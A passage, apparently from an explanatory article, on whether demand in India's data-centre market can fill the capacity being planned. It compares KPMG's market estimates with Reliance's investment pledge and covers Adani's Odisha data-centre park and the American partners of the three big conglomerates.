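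Demand will have to grow very quickly to fill all this capacity. KPMG's *From emerging demand hub to integrated data centre powerhouse* (2026) values the global data-centre market at about $160 billion in FY26 and India's share at 2% to 3%, rising to about 5% by FY30. If that is yearly revenue, the Indian market is worth $3 billion to $5 billion a year, while Ambani's pledge alone would mean investing more than $15 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Exports of computing, such as Meta's global work at Jamnagar, would have to make up much of the difference.

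Adani is the closest rival, because it is also a conglomerate with its own solar farms and a very large pledge, of $100 billion by 2035. In September one of its subsidiaries won approval for a ₹1.04 lakh crore (about $11 billion) data-centre park in Odisha, on the east coast, according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026). India's three big conglomerates in this business now each have one major American customer or partner: Google for Adani, at Visakhapatnam; OpenAI for Tata; and Meta for Reliance.
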